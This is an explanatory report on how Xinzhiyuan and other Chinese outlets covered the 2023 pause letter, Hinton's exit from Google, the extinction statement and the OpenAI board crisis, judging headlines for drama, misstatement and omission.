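# Xinzhiyuan (AI Era, 新智元) and Chinese media coverage of AI risk in 2023

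## Xinzhiyuan, WeChat news and the four events of 2023

Xinzhiyuan (新智元, AI Era) is a Chinese news outlet that covers artificial intelligence and publishes mainly through WeChat, the app most people in China use for messaging and for much of their news. People who follow Chinese AI news often describe it as sensational. They may mean that its reports are dramatic in tone or that they are inaccurate, which would require different evidence to show.

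Much of that evidence comes from 2023. Between March and November, technology media around the world covered four stories from North America about the dangers of AI: an open letter asking for a pause in the training of the most powerful systems, the scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, a one-sentence statement about extinction, and the dismissal and return of Sam Altman as head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. All four touched on existential risk, which here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, though the OpenAI story did so mainly through one report that relied on anonymous sources. The original wording survives in each case, so readers can compare a Chinese report with what people wrote or said.

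### The outlet and its closest rivals

Yang Jing (杨静) founded Xinzhiyuan in 2015. Yang was then a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which is affiliated with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, according to *The WeChat AI Field Guide* from ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter about China and technology. The guide describes the outlet as one of the earliest and most successful Chinese media start-ups to specialise in AI. Yang was still chief executive in September 2026, according to the headline of a post on the portal NetEase (网易) marking the outlet's eleventh anniversary and the launch of its new website, *新智元11周年官网上线！AI帮CEO杨静找回了金宝街奶奶家* (2026).

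ChinaTalk also credits Xinzhiyuan with hosting the first World AI Conference in 2016. This was presumably a separate event from the Shanghai conference of the same name, which began in 2018, but it suggests that the company did more than publish articles. Chinese trade media usually earn money from advertising, sponsored posts and events, but ChinaTalk gives no figures for Xinzhiyuan's income from these and does not name its shareholders. Any claim that a particular investor or advertiser shaped its 2023 coverage would therefore be a guess.

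The size of the audience is only slightly clearer. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that the outlet has millions of followers, but this is a rough figure for 2026 and doesn't show how many people opened a given post in 2023.

ChinaTalk describes Xinzhiyuan's output as a mixture of stories repackaged from Western technology media, accessible explanations of new research, and material for enthusiasts, with little original reporting. Where a report repackages an English one, the two can be compared. Some errors will already have been in the English source. An editor who faithfully translates an American newspaper's mistake can be blamed for not checking it, but hardly for inventing it.

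Xinzhiyuan's most direct competitors for readers are two other specialist outlets, Synced (机器之心) and QbitAI (量子位). Synced, also founded in 2015, follows machine-learning research much more closely than general technology publications do and keeps its own directory of AI models. QbitAI is an AI-focused media start-up. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* describes it as a news portal, and ChinaTalk finds its coverage relatively accessible and quick to take up popular trends.

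### How a post reaches its readers

A WeChat official account is a publishing channel inside the app. Anyone can open one, and government bodies, newspapers and companies all have them. ChinaTalk compares the system to Substack, the newsletter platform, because users subscribe to accounts and receive their articles in a feed. Xinzhiyuan's posts appear there alongside those of the other accounts a user follows, in what ChinaTalk describes as mostly chronological order.

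At that point a reader sees little more than a headline, a picture and the name of the account. Posts also spread by forwarding. When someone sends an article to a friend or a group chat, or shares it with all their contacts, it appears as a small card with the headline on it. A printed newspaper can show that a story is important by putting it on page one, even under a quiet headline. An official account has no equivalent of page one, so the headline has to show how important the story is as well as what it is about, and it has to do so again each time someone forwards the post.

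WeChat also shows readers how many times people have opened an article, up to 100,000, after which the counter reads "100,000+". Advertisers and rivals can see that number too, which gives every account on the platform, including Synced and QbitAI, a reason to write urgent headlines. This does not prove that any one editor exaggerated for clicks. If Xinzhiyuan's headlines turn out to be sensational, the next question is whether they are more sensational than those of competitors who face the same incentive.

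Mistakes in WeChat articles are awkward to correct. An account can make only small changes after publication, so an editor who regrets a headline generally has to delete the article and publish it again. Readers cannot always point out errors either, because accounts often restrict comments. ChinaTalk describes these restrictions as a weakness of WeChat for readers who want more context than an article provides, and recommends open forums such as the question-and-answer site Zhihu instead.

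Other sites can also syndicate, or republish, an outlet's WeChat posts. They include the business news site 36Kr, the financial portal Sina Finance and The Paper, a state-owned news site based in Shanghai. Syndication reaches readers who have never subscribed to Xinzhiyuan and may not know its name. It also puts a copy on the open web, where search engines find it more easily than they find anything inside WeChat. These copies are convenient for studying the coverage of 2023, but an editor at the receiving site may have shortened the text or written a new headline. A lurid headline on a syndicated copy is therefore good evidence of what that site's readers saw, but weaker evidence of what Xinzhiyuan wrote, unless the original post has the same headline.

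### The pause letter, March 2023

The earliest of the four events began with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not agree on one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

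The signatories wrote that their request did "not mean a pause on AI development in general". They wanted to step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models, and did not ask for GPT-4 to be switched off. Laboratories were to spend the time on shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and research was to shift towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. The final paragraph hopes for a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has.

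But the letter itself uses alarming language. Its second paragraph includes the questions of whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". A Chinese article that put those phrases near the top would be both dramatic and accurately translated. A fair comparison would therefore be with the letter's original wording, including its alarming passages.

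English-language reporters were sometimes imprecise too. Fortune (2023) opened its report of 29 March with a call for "a six-month moratorium on the development of advanced A.I. systems". That sentence leaves out the GPT-4 threshold and turns a minimum of six months into a fixed term. A reader who stopped there would have imagined a broader ban than the signatories proposed. Similar imprecision in a Chinese report would still be a fault, but hardly one peculiar to China or to Xinzhiyuan.

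The number of signatories depends on the date, and some of the early names were false. Fortune counted more than 1,100 on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, while the institute's copy of 5 May gives 27,565. In a Q&A published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (2023) explained that people had shared the letter on social media before the agreed release time, and that somebody had maliciously added names before the institute was ready. An outlet that reported a false signatory on 29 March had therefore copied an error from the institute's list. One that repeated the name a week later had less excuse, because the institute had by then disclosed the problem. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, did sign the letter, so Chinese editors could mention a Chinese signatory.

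### Hinton's departure from Google, May 2023

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview by Cade Metz revealing that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google. Hinton, then 75, had helped develop the methods neural networks use to learn, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. Journalists often call him the godfather of AI. He told Metz that a part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

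English-language reports can drop the words "a part of him" as easily as translations can. A headline saying that Hinton regrets his life's work overstates what he told Metz. It is not a wild distortion, since he did express regret, but it leaves out that his feelings were divided. The omission matters less if the article gives the full remark lower down, though only for those who read that far.

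Metz wrote that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter that the article implied he had left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google, and added that the company "has acted very responsibly".

Hinton's interview and his tweet correcting the record came out within hours of each other on 1 May. A Chinese editor had good grounds to write that Hinton had quit to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The claim that he had quit in protest at Google was poorly supported, and after the tweet an editor had no good reason to believe it. A report that made no false claim about his motive but left out the tweet is harder to judge, because readers might well assume a quarrel with Google, the impression Hinton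 had tried to correct.

### The extinction statement, 30 May 2023

Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

This sentence leaves little room for error, which makes it a useful test of reporting. The signatories gave no probability or date for extinction. They also didn't ask anyone to stop training AI systems. That request came from the pause letter, and a report that merges the two may attribute it to people who never made it. "Experts warn that AI could cause human extinction" is a fair summary, but "experts predict that AI will cause human extinction" turns a risk into a forecast. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority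 of the same order as nuclear war, but they did not claim that the two dangers were equally likely.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short. In its introduction, it explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted a succinct text to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. The signatories include Hinton, Altman, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main competitors. The names are a large part of the news because people who were building these systems had signed a warning about them. Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University also signed, as did Yi Zeng again. An article that named only the Americans and Europeans would have been accurate, but it would have made the concern look purely Western.

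### The OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

On Friday 17 November, already early Saturday in Beijing, OpenAI announced that its board had removed Altman as chief executive. The board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in their duties, but it gave no example. Over the weekend investors pressed for his return, and most of the company's staff then threatened to leave. By 22 November OpenAI and Altman had agreed that he would come back under a largely new board.

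OpenAI's board gave little detail in its announcement and did not mention safety. Safety was still an obvious guess, because the board controlled a non-profit whose stated mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and one of the directors who voted against Altman was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was leading work on how to control future systems. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for a few days, wrote on Twitter that a specific disagreement about safety had not been the reason for Altman's removal.

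On 22 November, Reuters reported that several researchers had sent the board a letter before the dismissal, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The report linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which some at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and said it had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The mathematics Q* had reportedly solved was at grade-school level. The sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances.

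OpenAI disputed part of this account. Citing one source, Reuters had reported that the company acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff from Mira Murati, its chief technology officer. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Murati had told employees what the media were reporting but had not commented on whether the reports were accurate. A person familiar with the matter told the technology site The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

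Of the four events, this is the one an editor could get most wrong without inventing a fact. A Reuters report contained all the dramatic details but hedged them, and hedges are the first thing editors cut to fit a story into a headline. A headline such as "OpenAI fired Altman because it had created a dangerous superintelligence" leaves out the unnamed sources, the unseen letter, the school-level mathematics and the longer list of grievances. It also contradicts the only reason the board had given. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. No editor could have known that in November 2023, so a report should be judged against what was available on the day it was published.

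### Three tests for a report

"Sensational" covers several faults that are worth keeping apart. Dramatic wording is language that raises urgency or emotion without changing what the writer claims. A misstatement is a report that is stronger than its source, or different from it. Omission means leaving out a part of the source that would change the reader's understanding of it. A short pair of headlines about the pause letter, both invented for this purpose, shows how little the tone of a headline reveals about its accuracy:

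- *Invented, loud:* "Late-night bombshell! Over a thousand sign plea to freeze all training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months!!"
- *Invented, calm:* "Experts propose six-month suspension of AI research"

The loud headline is tiresome but accurate. It gives the threshold, the minimum length and the number of signatories. The calm headline could run in a financial newspaper, but it contains a misstatement, because the signatories expressly did not ask for a suspension of AI research. Omissions usually occur in the article's text. If the article under the loud headline never mentioned that AI development in general could continue, some readers would form the same false belief that the calm headline states directly.

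Drama is not always this easy to tell from misstatement. Chinese headlines, like English tabloid ones, use figures of speech that nobody takes literally, and a word-for-word translation can make them look like factual claims. A workable test is what an ordinary reader would believe after reading the words. Wording that only makes the news feel big is dramatic, but a report that leads readers to believe Hinton had denounced Google has misstated something, however plain the phrase. The headline and the article also need to be judged separately, since many people on WeChat see only the headline.

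Omissions are harder to judge, because every news report leaves out most of its source. Omitting the sentence about AI development in general does harm, unlike omitting a list of minor signatories, because that sentence sets the scope of the whole request.

An editor's reason for leaving something out is even harder to establish. Self-censorship is when a writer or editor omits something to avoid trouble with the authorities, without a direct order. The motive is plausible for any Chinese outlet, since Tencent, which owns WeChat, removes posts and closes accounts that break the state's content rules. But an editor might make the same cut to save space or because they expect readers to find the material dull. Zilan Qian writes in ChinaTalk that 36Kr published a heavily shortened translation of her article on AI companions in China and America. The translation omitted a comparison of the two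 countries' regulatory concerns and a section linking the Chinese government's interest in AI boyfriends to the low birth rate. It also changed "Inside the Great Firewall", a reference to China's internet controls, to "inside the Great Wall". Qian guessed that the translator made the cuts partly out of political caution and partly because the article was too long.

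## How Xinzhiyuan reported the four events

No 2023 post firmly credited to Xinzhiyuan was available for any of the four events, either on WeChat or as a syndicated copy, so its coverage can't be assessed here. That includes its headlines, its use of critics such as Yann LeCun and its treatment of Q*. The outlet's reputation can't stand in for the posts, because they would be needed to test whether that reputation is accurate.

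Other sources show what a Chinese editor could have known at the time, and so which mistakes were avoidable. Anyone who finds a Xinzhiyuan post can check it against those sources if the copy shows its date and credits 新智元, ideally with the account ID, AI_era.

### The pause letter and its critics

On 29 March, BigDATAwire (2023), a trade publication about data technology, reported that top AI researchers were split over the pause letter. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had said publicly that he did not sign. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of Abacus.AI, called the letter "ludicrous" and asked, "How would you pause China from doing something like this?"

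Whether a post without these critics fails the omission test depends on its source. If the writer used an article like BigDATAwire's and kept the famous signatories but cut LeCun's refusal, readers saw only one side. A post based on the letter alone would have had no such refusal to leave out, so it would be thin but not distorted, unless it also claimed that the field agreed.

Reddy's question is awkward in a different way, because it uses China as the reason America shouldn't pause. A Chinese editor might have cut the question as politically risky, or put it in the headline because it was bound to interest Chinese readers.

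Political caution is a less convincing explanation for leaving out the Chinese signatory Yi Zeng. On 12 May the state-owned Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily published an interview in which 沈 (2023) asked Zeng why he thought the pause was necessary. He answered that companies were rushing into large models while few talked about preventing the risks, and that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become real within weeks. He said a six-month pause would be better than no preparation, but not enough. He also considered the threat from AI comparable to climate change and possibly more urgent.

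A state-owned newspaper printed a Chinese scientist's case for the pause at some length, which suggests that the subject was not off limits that spring. But this is only one interview, published six weeks after the letter, and an editor in late March may have been less sure of what was acceptable.

In the interview's opening sentence, 沈 describes a call to pause the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Both the GPT-4 threshold and the six-month minimum fit into one line of Chinese, so an outlet that described the letter as a call to halt AI research could not reasonably blame the length limit.

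### Hinton's reasons for leaving

Hinton's objection to the New York Times article reached other newsrooms quickly. On 2 May the German international broadcaster DW covered it in two short sentences in the second paragraph of *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), including his denial that he had left to criticise Google. A Chinese writer posting within hours of the original interview might have missed the correction, but one posting on 3 May or later would have had little excuse for missing it.

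Some wordings are harder to classify. In the Wenhui Daily interview, 沈 asks Zeng about the warning Hinton issued "by resigning" (用离职). Hinton said he resigned so that he could give warnings freely, but the Chinese phrase makes the resignation itself the warning, and some readers would picture a protest. Still, the phrase doesn't name Google as the target, and Hinton was warning people about AI. It is probably best described as dramatic wording that comes close to misstatement. If Xinzhiyuan used a similar phrase, it would be unfair to treat it as a fault peculiar to a sensational outlet.

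### Who signed the extinction statement

Readers can quickly check a report of the extinction statement by looking at the names, because the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award took different positions. Yoshua Bengio signed both the pause letter and the statement. Hinton signed only the statement. LeCun signed neither, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted his absence from the statement. A Chinese headline announcing that "the three godfathers of AI" had warned of extinction would therefore be wrong, even if the article translated the statement perfectly. It would also be wrong to say that Hinton was repeating a call for a pause that he had signed in March.

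The Center for AI Safety's list also separates AI scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, from "other notable figures", including Altman. Calling all the signatories scientists is a small error, but it matters a little more in a headline, where it makes a statement by a mixed group of researchers, executives and public figures look like a scientific consensus.

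### Safety dispute or power struggle

A post about the OpenAI board crisis should be judged by what was known when it was published. Until Reuters reported on the researchers' letter on 22 November, editors had only the board's complaint about Altman's candour and a good deal of guesswork. "Safety dispute" and "power struggle" were both interpretations then, so an editor could fairly offer either as a possibility but not as the established cause.

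After the Reuters report, commentators guessed from the name Q* that the project combined Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best, with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path to a goal. Some compared it with the search techniques that Google DeepMind had used to play the board game Go. This informed speculation made the story far more interesting to technical readers. But a post that presented it as a description of what OpenAI had built would contain an error, whatever it said about Altman. A careful explanation of Q-learning could make the error harder to notice, because the explanation would be correct and only its connection to OpenAI's project would be a guess.

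The law firm's March 2024 review gives little support to either interpretation. According to Gerut (2024), in *萨姆·奥尔特曼证实重回OpenAI董事会*, an article on Fortune's Chinese site, the published summary ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development, which counts heavily against Q* as the cause. It also ruled out concerns about OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The remaining reason was a loss of trust, which the summary did not explain. That finding is compatible with a "power struggle" but doesn't confirm one.

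Gerut's article contains a misstatement, although its prose is sober and its headline, which says only that Altman is confirmed to be rejoining the board, is accurate. The first paragraph reports the firm's view that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. The next paragraph changes this to a finding that the board "should not" have dismissed him (不应该罢免). A board may be free to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and the firm's conclusion, as the first paragraph gives it, leaves open whether the directors chose well. A reader who remembered only the second version would think that the review had condemned their decision. The error may come from the English article or from its translation, and only comparing the two would settle which.

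## How other Chinese tech media reported the same events

Searches of the open web found no posts about any of the four events by Synced or QbitAI, Xinzhiyuan's closest rivals. Both almost certainly covered at least some of this news, but their posts probably don't survive outside WeChat.

The surviving coverage includes WeChat posts that other sites happened to copy, translations on Fortune's Chinese site, a vocabulary column from Tsinghua University and a report in the state-run Global Times. Some of these are hardly tech media. Several of the copies don't name the original publisher, so their faults can't be attributed to any particular outlet.

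### A pause on "research"

Most errors in reports on the pause letter concerned its scope. Redian News' copy of a WeChat post is headlined *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信,紧急呼吁AI实验室立即暂停研究* (roughly, "Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further! Musk leads a thousand signatories in urgently calling on AI labs to pause research immediately"). The opening exclamation is dramatic, but "pause research" (暂停研究) is wrong, because the letter asked labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

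The headline of another copied post, Redian News' *马斯克签署千人联名信*, departs further from the letter. It has the signatories declaring GPT-4 "too dangerous" (太危险) and insisting that all AI laboratories "must" pause research at once. The letter did not ask to stop GPT-4 itself, so the headline would mislead readers about both which systems the signatories wanted to stop and how much research they wanted to halt.

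The articles may have been more accurate than their headlines. Redian News doesn't name the WeChat account behind either post, and its copies have lost most of the running text. But the second copy retains several bullet points from a Chinese translation of the letter. These appear word for word in a complete translation that a Chinese writer attached to a post about the extinction statement two months later. That translation includes the letter's statement that the signatories did not want to pause AI development as a whole, so anyone who opened the article with the more dramatic headline probably found the correction further down.

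The translation is also less frightening than the English, because it shortens "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" to 超过、取代我们 ("surpass and replace us").

A restrained headline could be just as inaccurate. *【中国论坛热词解码】(第87期)专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023) is a column in which editors at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) teach English vocabulary from the news. Its headline, which means "Experts call for a pause on AI development", has no exclamation mark and doesn't mention Musk, but the signatories said they were not asking for such a pause.

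The column itself is much better. Under "moratorium", the editors quote the exact request, including the GPT-4 threshold and the six-month minimum, and under "hiatus" they explain that the signatories did not want a complete halt. They also quote Lian Jye Su, an analyst at ABI Research, who thought the concerns legitimate but called parts of the letter "ridiculous". In another entry they identify the Musk Foundation as the Future of Life Institute's biggest donor, which is useful context when so many headlines lead with Musk's signature.

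A Chinese article for cybersecurity readers, published soon after the letter, was more careful about the request. Its writer gave the threshold and the minimum term in Chinese but attached the full letter only in English, so readers who didn't know English would have missed the sentence about AI development in general. The writer didn't quote any critics either, and concluded that the race to build AI had perhaps become "out of control", the letter's own phrase.

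Neither the cybersecurity article nor the Tsinghua column mentions a Chinese signatory, although *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), a survey of Chinese opinion published that April, notes that some Chinese professionals had signed. The Tsinghua editors probably missed them because they excerpted British and American news sites, which focused on Musk.

English-language journalists also widened the letter's scope. In a Fortune article about the extinction statement, Bove (2023) described the March letter as a call for "a six-month pause on advanced A.I. research", and the magazine's Chinese site translated the phrase faithfully. Chinese readers could therefore encounter the "pause research" error even when no Chinese editor had exaggerated.

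### Hinton's regret, and his reasons

GeekPark (极客公园), a Chinese technology publication, headlined its article on Hinton "'Godfather of AI' leaves Google: regret and fear over his life's work". The Taiwanese site BlockTempo republished the piece with permission and included the original headline. The headline leaves out that only "a part of him" felt regret.

GeekPark probably took the wording from an American site. Ricker's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google with regrets and fears*, in The Verge, used almost exactly the same phrase. Prakash's (2023) *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, in Fortune, also dropped the qualification, in both the headline and the opening paragraph. The qualification would have been easy to keep in Chinese. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2023) wrote that Hinton now felt "a little regret" (有點遺憾) about his life's work, which isn't quite what he said but keeps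 his reservation.

Hinton later described milder regret to a Chinese outlet. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview from a 2025 conference, Jany Hejuan Zhao asked whether his work had helped push humanity into a dangerous future. He answered that without him things might have been delayed by a week or two, "so I don't feel that guilty". His feelings may have changed in two years, so the interview can't establish what he felt in May 2023, but it fits mixed regret better than the regret in the headlines.

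The body of GeekPark's article reports Hinton's tweet about Google but misstates his reason for leaving. In its paraphrase, he left so that he could alert people to the dangers of AI without harming Google (不傷害到 Google). This implies he wanted to protect his former employer, when he meant that he no longer had to weigh its interests. TechNews translated the same tweet correctly.

GeekPark's writer then speculates that Hinton had perhaps realised that nobody, even inside Google, knew who was deciding the direction of its AI. Much of the rest of the article summarises another publication's feature on the troubles of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the writer asks in a subheading who will leave next. The article includes Hinton's praise for Google, but a reader could easily finish it believing that he left because the company was badly run.

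GeekPark's article also exaggerates how suddenly Hinton changed his mind. It describes a 180-degree turn in little more than a month, from admiring GPT-4 to fearing AI. But the article contradicts this by quoting a March interview in which Hinton had already declined to rule out that AI would wipe out humanity, and by adding that he had been thinking about the dangers all along.

### Extinction from AI, or of AI

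One Chinese post translated the beginning of the extinction statement as 降低人工智能灭绝的风险. On its own, this can mean "reduce the risk of AI going extinct", because it doesn't show that AI is the cause and humanity the victim. Adding 导致人类 ("causing humanity's") before 灭绝 ("extinction") would have removed the ambiguity. The Center for AI Safety's English sentence doesn't mention humanity either, but the word "from" makes AI the source of the danger.

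The line is a clumsy translation, but it probably misled few readers, because the same writer explains that the signatories feared human extinction and includes the English sentence. It would only have confused someone who saw it without the rest of the post.

In the same post, the writer makes a less noticeable but more important change by reporting that the signatories wanted people to regard AI as a risk equal (同等) to pandemics and nuclear war. Their sentence was about the priority the world should give to reducing the risk. Bove's English article begins with a similar overstatement, that AI poses threats "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics".

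Bove covers the critics' objections, and the Chinese translation keeps them. Some experts argued that talk of future extinction was counterproductive while AI was already spreading misinformation and bias. Others suspected chief executives such as Altman of talking about extinction to distract from those problems. The writer of the clumsily translated post, by contrast, never mentions that the statement was disputed.

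One copy of Fortune's Chinese text lacks Hinton's explanation of why he had not signed the pause letter, which was that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. It also lacks Altman's warning to Congress that regulation was insufficient, and the extinction statement itself, although the sentence introducing the statement is still there and ends in a colon. A technical fault is a much more likely cause than self-censorship. An editor might have cut Hinton's remark for political reasons, but had no reason to cut the statement the article was about.

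### Palace intrigue at OpenAI

Chinese writers used royal imagery almost as soon as OpenAI dismissed Altman. The headline of *突发!Sam Altman被赶下OpenAI CEO 宝座* (2023), a repost that does not identify the original outlet, means "Breaking! Sam Altman driven from the throne of OpenAI CEO". The text below it is a sober summary of the company's announcement, but the writer says both that Altman was fired (解雇) and that he resigned as chief executive (辞去). The headline is more accurate than the claim that he resigned.

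世昕 (2023), writing for the outlet 刺猬公社, took the metaphor much further. The article presents the crisis as 72 hours of 宫斗, the imperial court scheming found in many Chinese television dramas. In its dramatic wording, the other directors put Altman on "trial", and "axemen" (刀斧手), the hidden killers of old Chinese stories, are ready for him before the meeting starts.

According to 世昕, Sutskever told Altman that the board had voted four to two to remove him. Four of the six board members did support the removal: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. But 世昕 also writes that Brockman was absent and knew nothing about the vote. If so, he is very unlikely to have voted against the removal.

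Coinlive's *The whole story of OpenAI's coup*, a Chinese account posted without its original publisher's name, is more coherent. It says that four directors agreed among themselves, the full board never met, and neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to vote. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reports Brockman's public accusation, which fits this account. The "two" in 世昕's figure probably comes from subtracting four from six. The difference matters because a vote of four to two suggests that Altman argued his case and lost, while in Coinlive's account he learned of a decision already made.

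世昕 also writes that the board removed Brockman as both chairman and president. OpenAI had announced that he would no longer be chairman but would remain president, and he then resigned.

Despite the references to axemen, 世昕 treats the crisis as more than a quarrel over power. The last part of the article describes a conflict between scientists who feared losing control of AI and Altman, who was pushing to sell it. 世昕 first presents this only as a possible explanation, but later calls the crisis "fundamentally" a dispute over the company's direction. Sutskever had given that view some support by telling staff that the board was doing its duty to the non-profit's mission, but no one outside the board could know that it was right.

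The account on Coinlive contains a stronger safety claim. According to this account, on the Thursday before the dismissal, Sutskever had two technical employees brief the three outside directors on serious safety and stability problems, and he and the directors then decided to fire Altman. The writer hedges this with 有报道称, "there are reports that", but does not identify the reports, so readers cannot check them. If the story were true, safety would have been the immediate cause of the dismissal, which is not what Shear said that month or what the law firm later found.

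Fortune's Chinese site was the most careful about explaining why Altman was removed. Confino (2023), in *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?*, wrote that even industry insiders did not know why the board had acted, and offered two possibilities: Altman's outside business plans, which included a chip company, and a disagreement about how fast to develop a dangerous technology. The Chinese headline describes the staff's response as 暴动 (a riot or armed uprising), which is only slightly stronger than Confino's English word, "mutinous".

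The translator also dropped a more important hedge. Confino wrote of "a technology that some see as an existential threat to humans", but the Chinese version calls it a technology that threatens human survival, which presents a disputed opinion as fact. The translation credits both a translator and a reviser.

The Global Times' English-language report *Chinese netizens let their imaginations run wild as Sam Altman returns* (2023) quotes the joke that "even Netflix couldn't write this", and a post in which a time traveller arranges Altman's dismissal to save humanity from ChatGPT. It also relays a gloomier opinion, that a few humans had tried to slow AI down and had been powerless against capitalists. State media could evidently publish talk of existential risk, at least in English and when attributed to internet users.

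The paper also quotes Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who said China had avoided such a controversy because its government had regulated AI quickly. The reporter notes that much about the dismissal remained unclear, but omits the only reason the board had given, Altman's lack of candour.

None of these accounts covers Q*. Those with dates appeared on or before 22 November, the day Reuters broke the story, so they don't show how Chinese outlets handled it.

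### Whether Xinzhiyuan stood out

GeekPark and 刺猬公社 both published dramatic wording and misstatements about these events, so neither fault was unique to Xinzhiyuan, though a sample like this can't show how common they were. The two pause-letter headlines aren't evidence about other outlets, because the accounts that published them are unknown and either could be Xinzhiyuan's own.

The sample is also no basis for ranking the outlets or for calling Xinzhiyuan typical of them. Sites that copy posts to attract visitors probably prefer lively ones, which would make WeChat coverage look more sensational than it was. Editors may also have deleted posts whose headlines they regretted, which would have the opposite effect. A fair comparison would need posts by Xinzhiyuan, Synced and QbitAI on the same event, published within a day or so of one another and taken from the original accounts.

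| Outlet | Event | Dramatic wording | Misstatement | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown WeChat accounts, copied by Redian News | Pause letter | "Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further!" | "Pause research"; GPT-4 itself "too dangerous" | Unclear, as most of the text is lost |
| Tsinghua CISS | Pause letter | None | Headline has a pause on all AI development; the text corrects it | Chinese signatories |
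| Cybersecurity article | Pause letter | Little | None found | Critics; limits of the request given only in English |
| GeekPark, copied by BlockTempo | Hinton | "Regret and fear" | "180-degree turn"; left so as not to harm Google | "A part of him" |
| Fortune China, translating Bove | Extinction statement | Little | March letter described as a pause on research | None clearly deliberate |
| 刺猬公社, article by 世昕 | OpenAI crisis | Palace intrigue, "axemen" | Vote of four to two; Brockman removed as president | None serious |
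| Fortune China, translating Confino | OpenAI crisis | Staff "riot" | Threat to human survival stated as fact | None serious |
| Global Times | OpenAI crisis | Netflix and time-travel jokes | None found | The board's stated reason |

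## What studies of Chinese AI coverage found

Four studies of Chinese writing about AI are relevant to Xinzhiyuan's reputation, but none measures how outlets covered the four events of 2023. Two are about Western essays published in 2024 or later, one covers nothing after 2020, and one is about investigative journalism, which Xinzhiyuan does little of. The two on Western essays are the most useful because they examine posts that Xinzhiyuan definitely published.

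### Sixty-one sources on four essays

Calvin Duff carried out the larger of these two studies during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and AI Frontiers published it in May 2026. Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays by writers who all expect superintelligent AI within a few years. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligent AI. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an American race with China towards superintelligence. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and some defences.

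Of the 61 sources, more than 20 covered "AI 2027", more than 20 covered Amodei's essay, 13 covered "Situational Awareness" and six covered "Superintelligence Strategy". Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that the writer took no position on the essay. The figure does not measure dramatic wording or misstatement, so a post with a lurid headline and a serious mistranslation could still count as neutral.

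In AI Frontiers, Duff places Xinzhiyuan with Synced among the highest-quality sources. The day after Amodei published his essay in January 2026, Xinzhiyuan posted a summary that compared the coming powers of AI to a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity. Duff calls it "breathless" but also "faithful, earnest", and notes that Xinzhiyuan described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of American controls on chip exports to China.

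Duff had read many competing posts, but this favourable judgement is still one reader's, and Duff doesn't give criteria for quality or compare the summary with the essay passage by passage. Amodei also describes the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat. Duff doesn't say whether Xinzhiyuan's summary included this, and its faithfulness depends partly on that.

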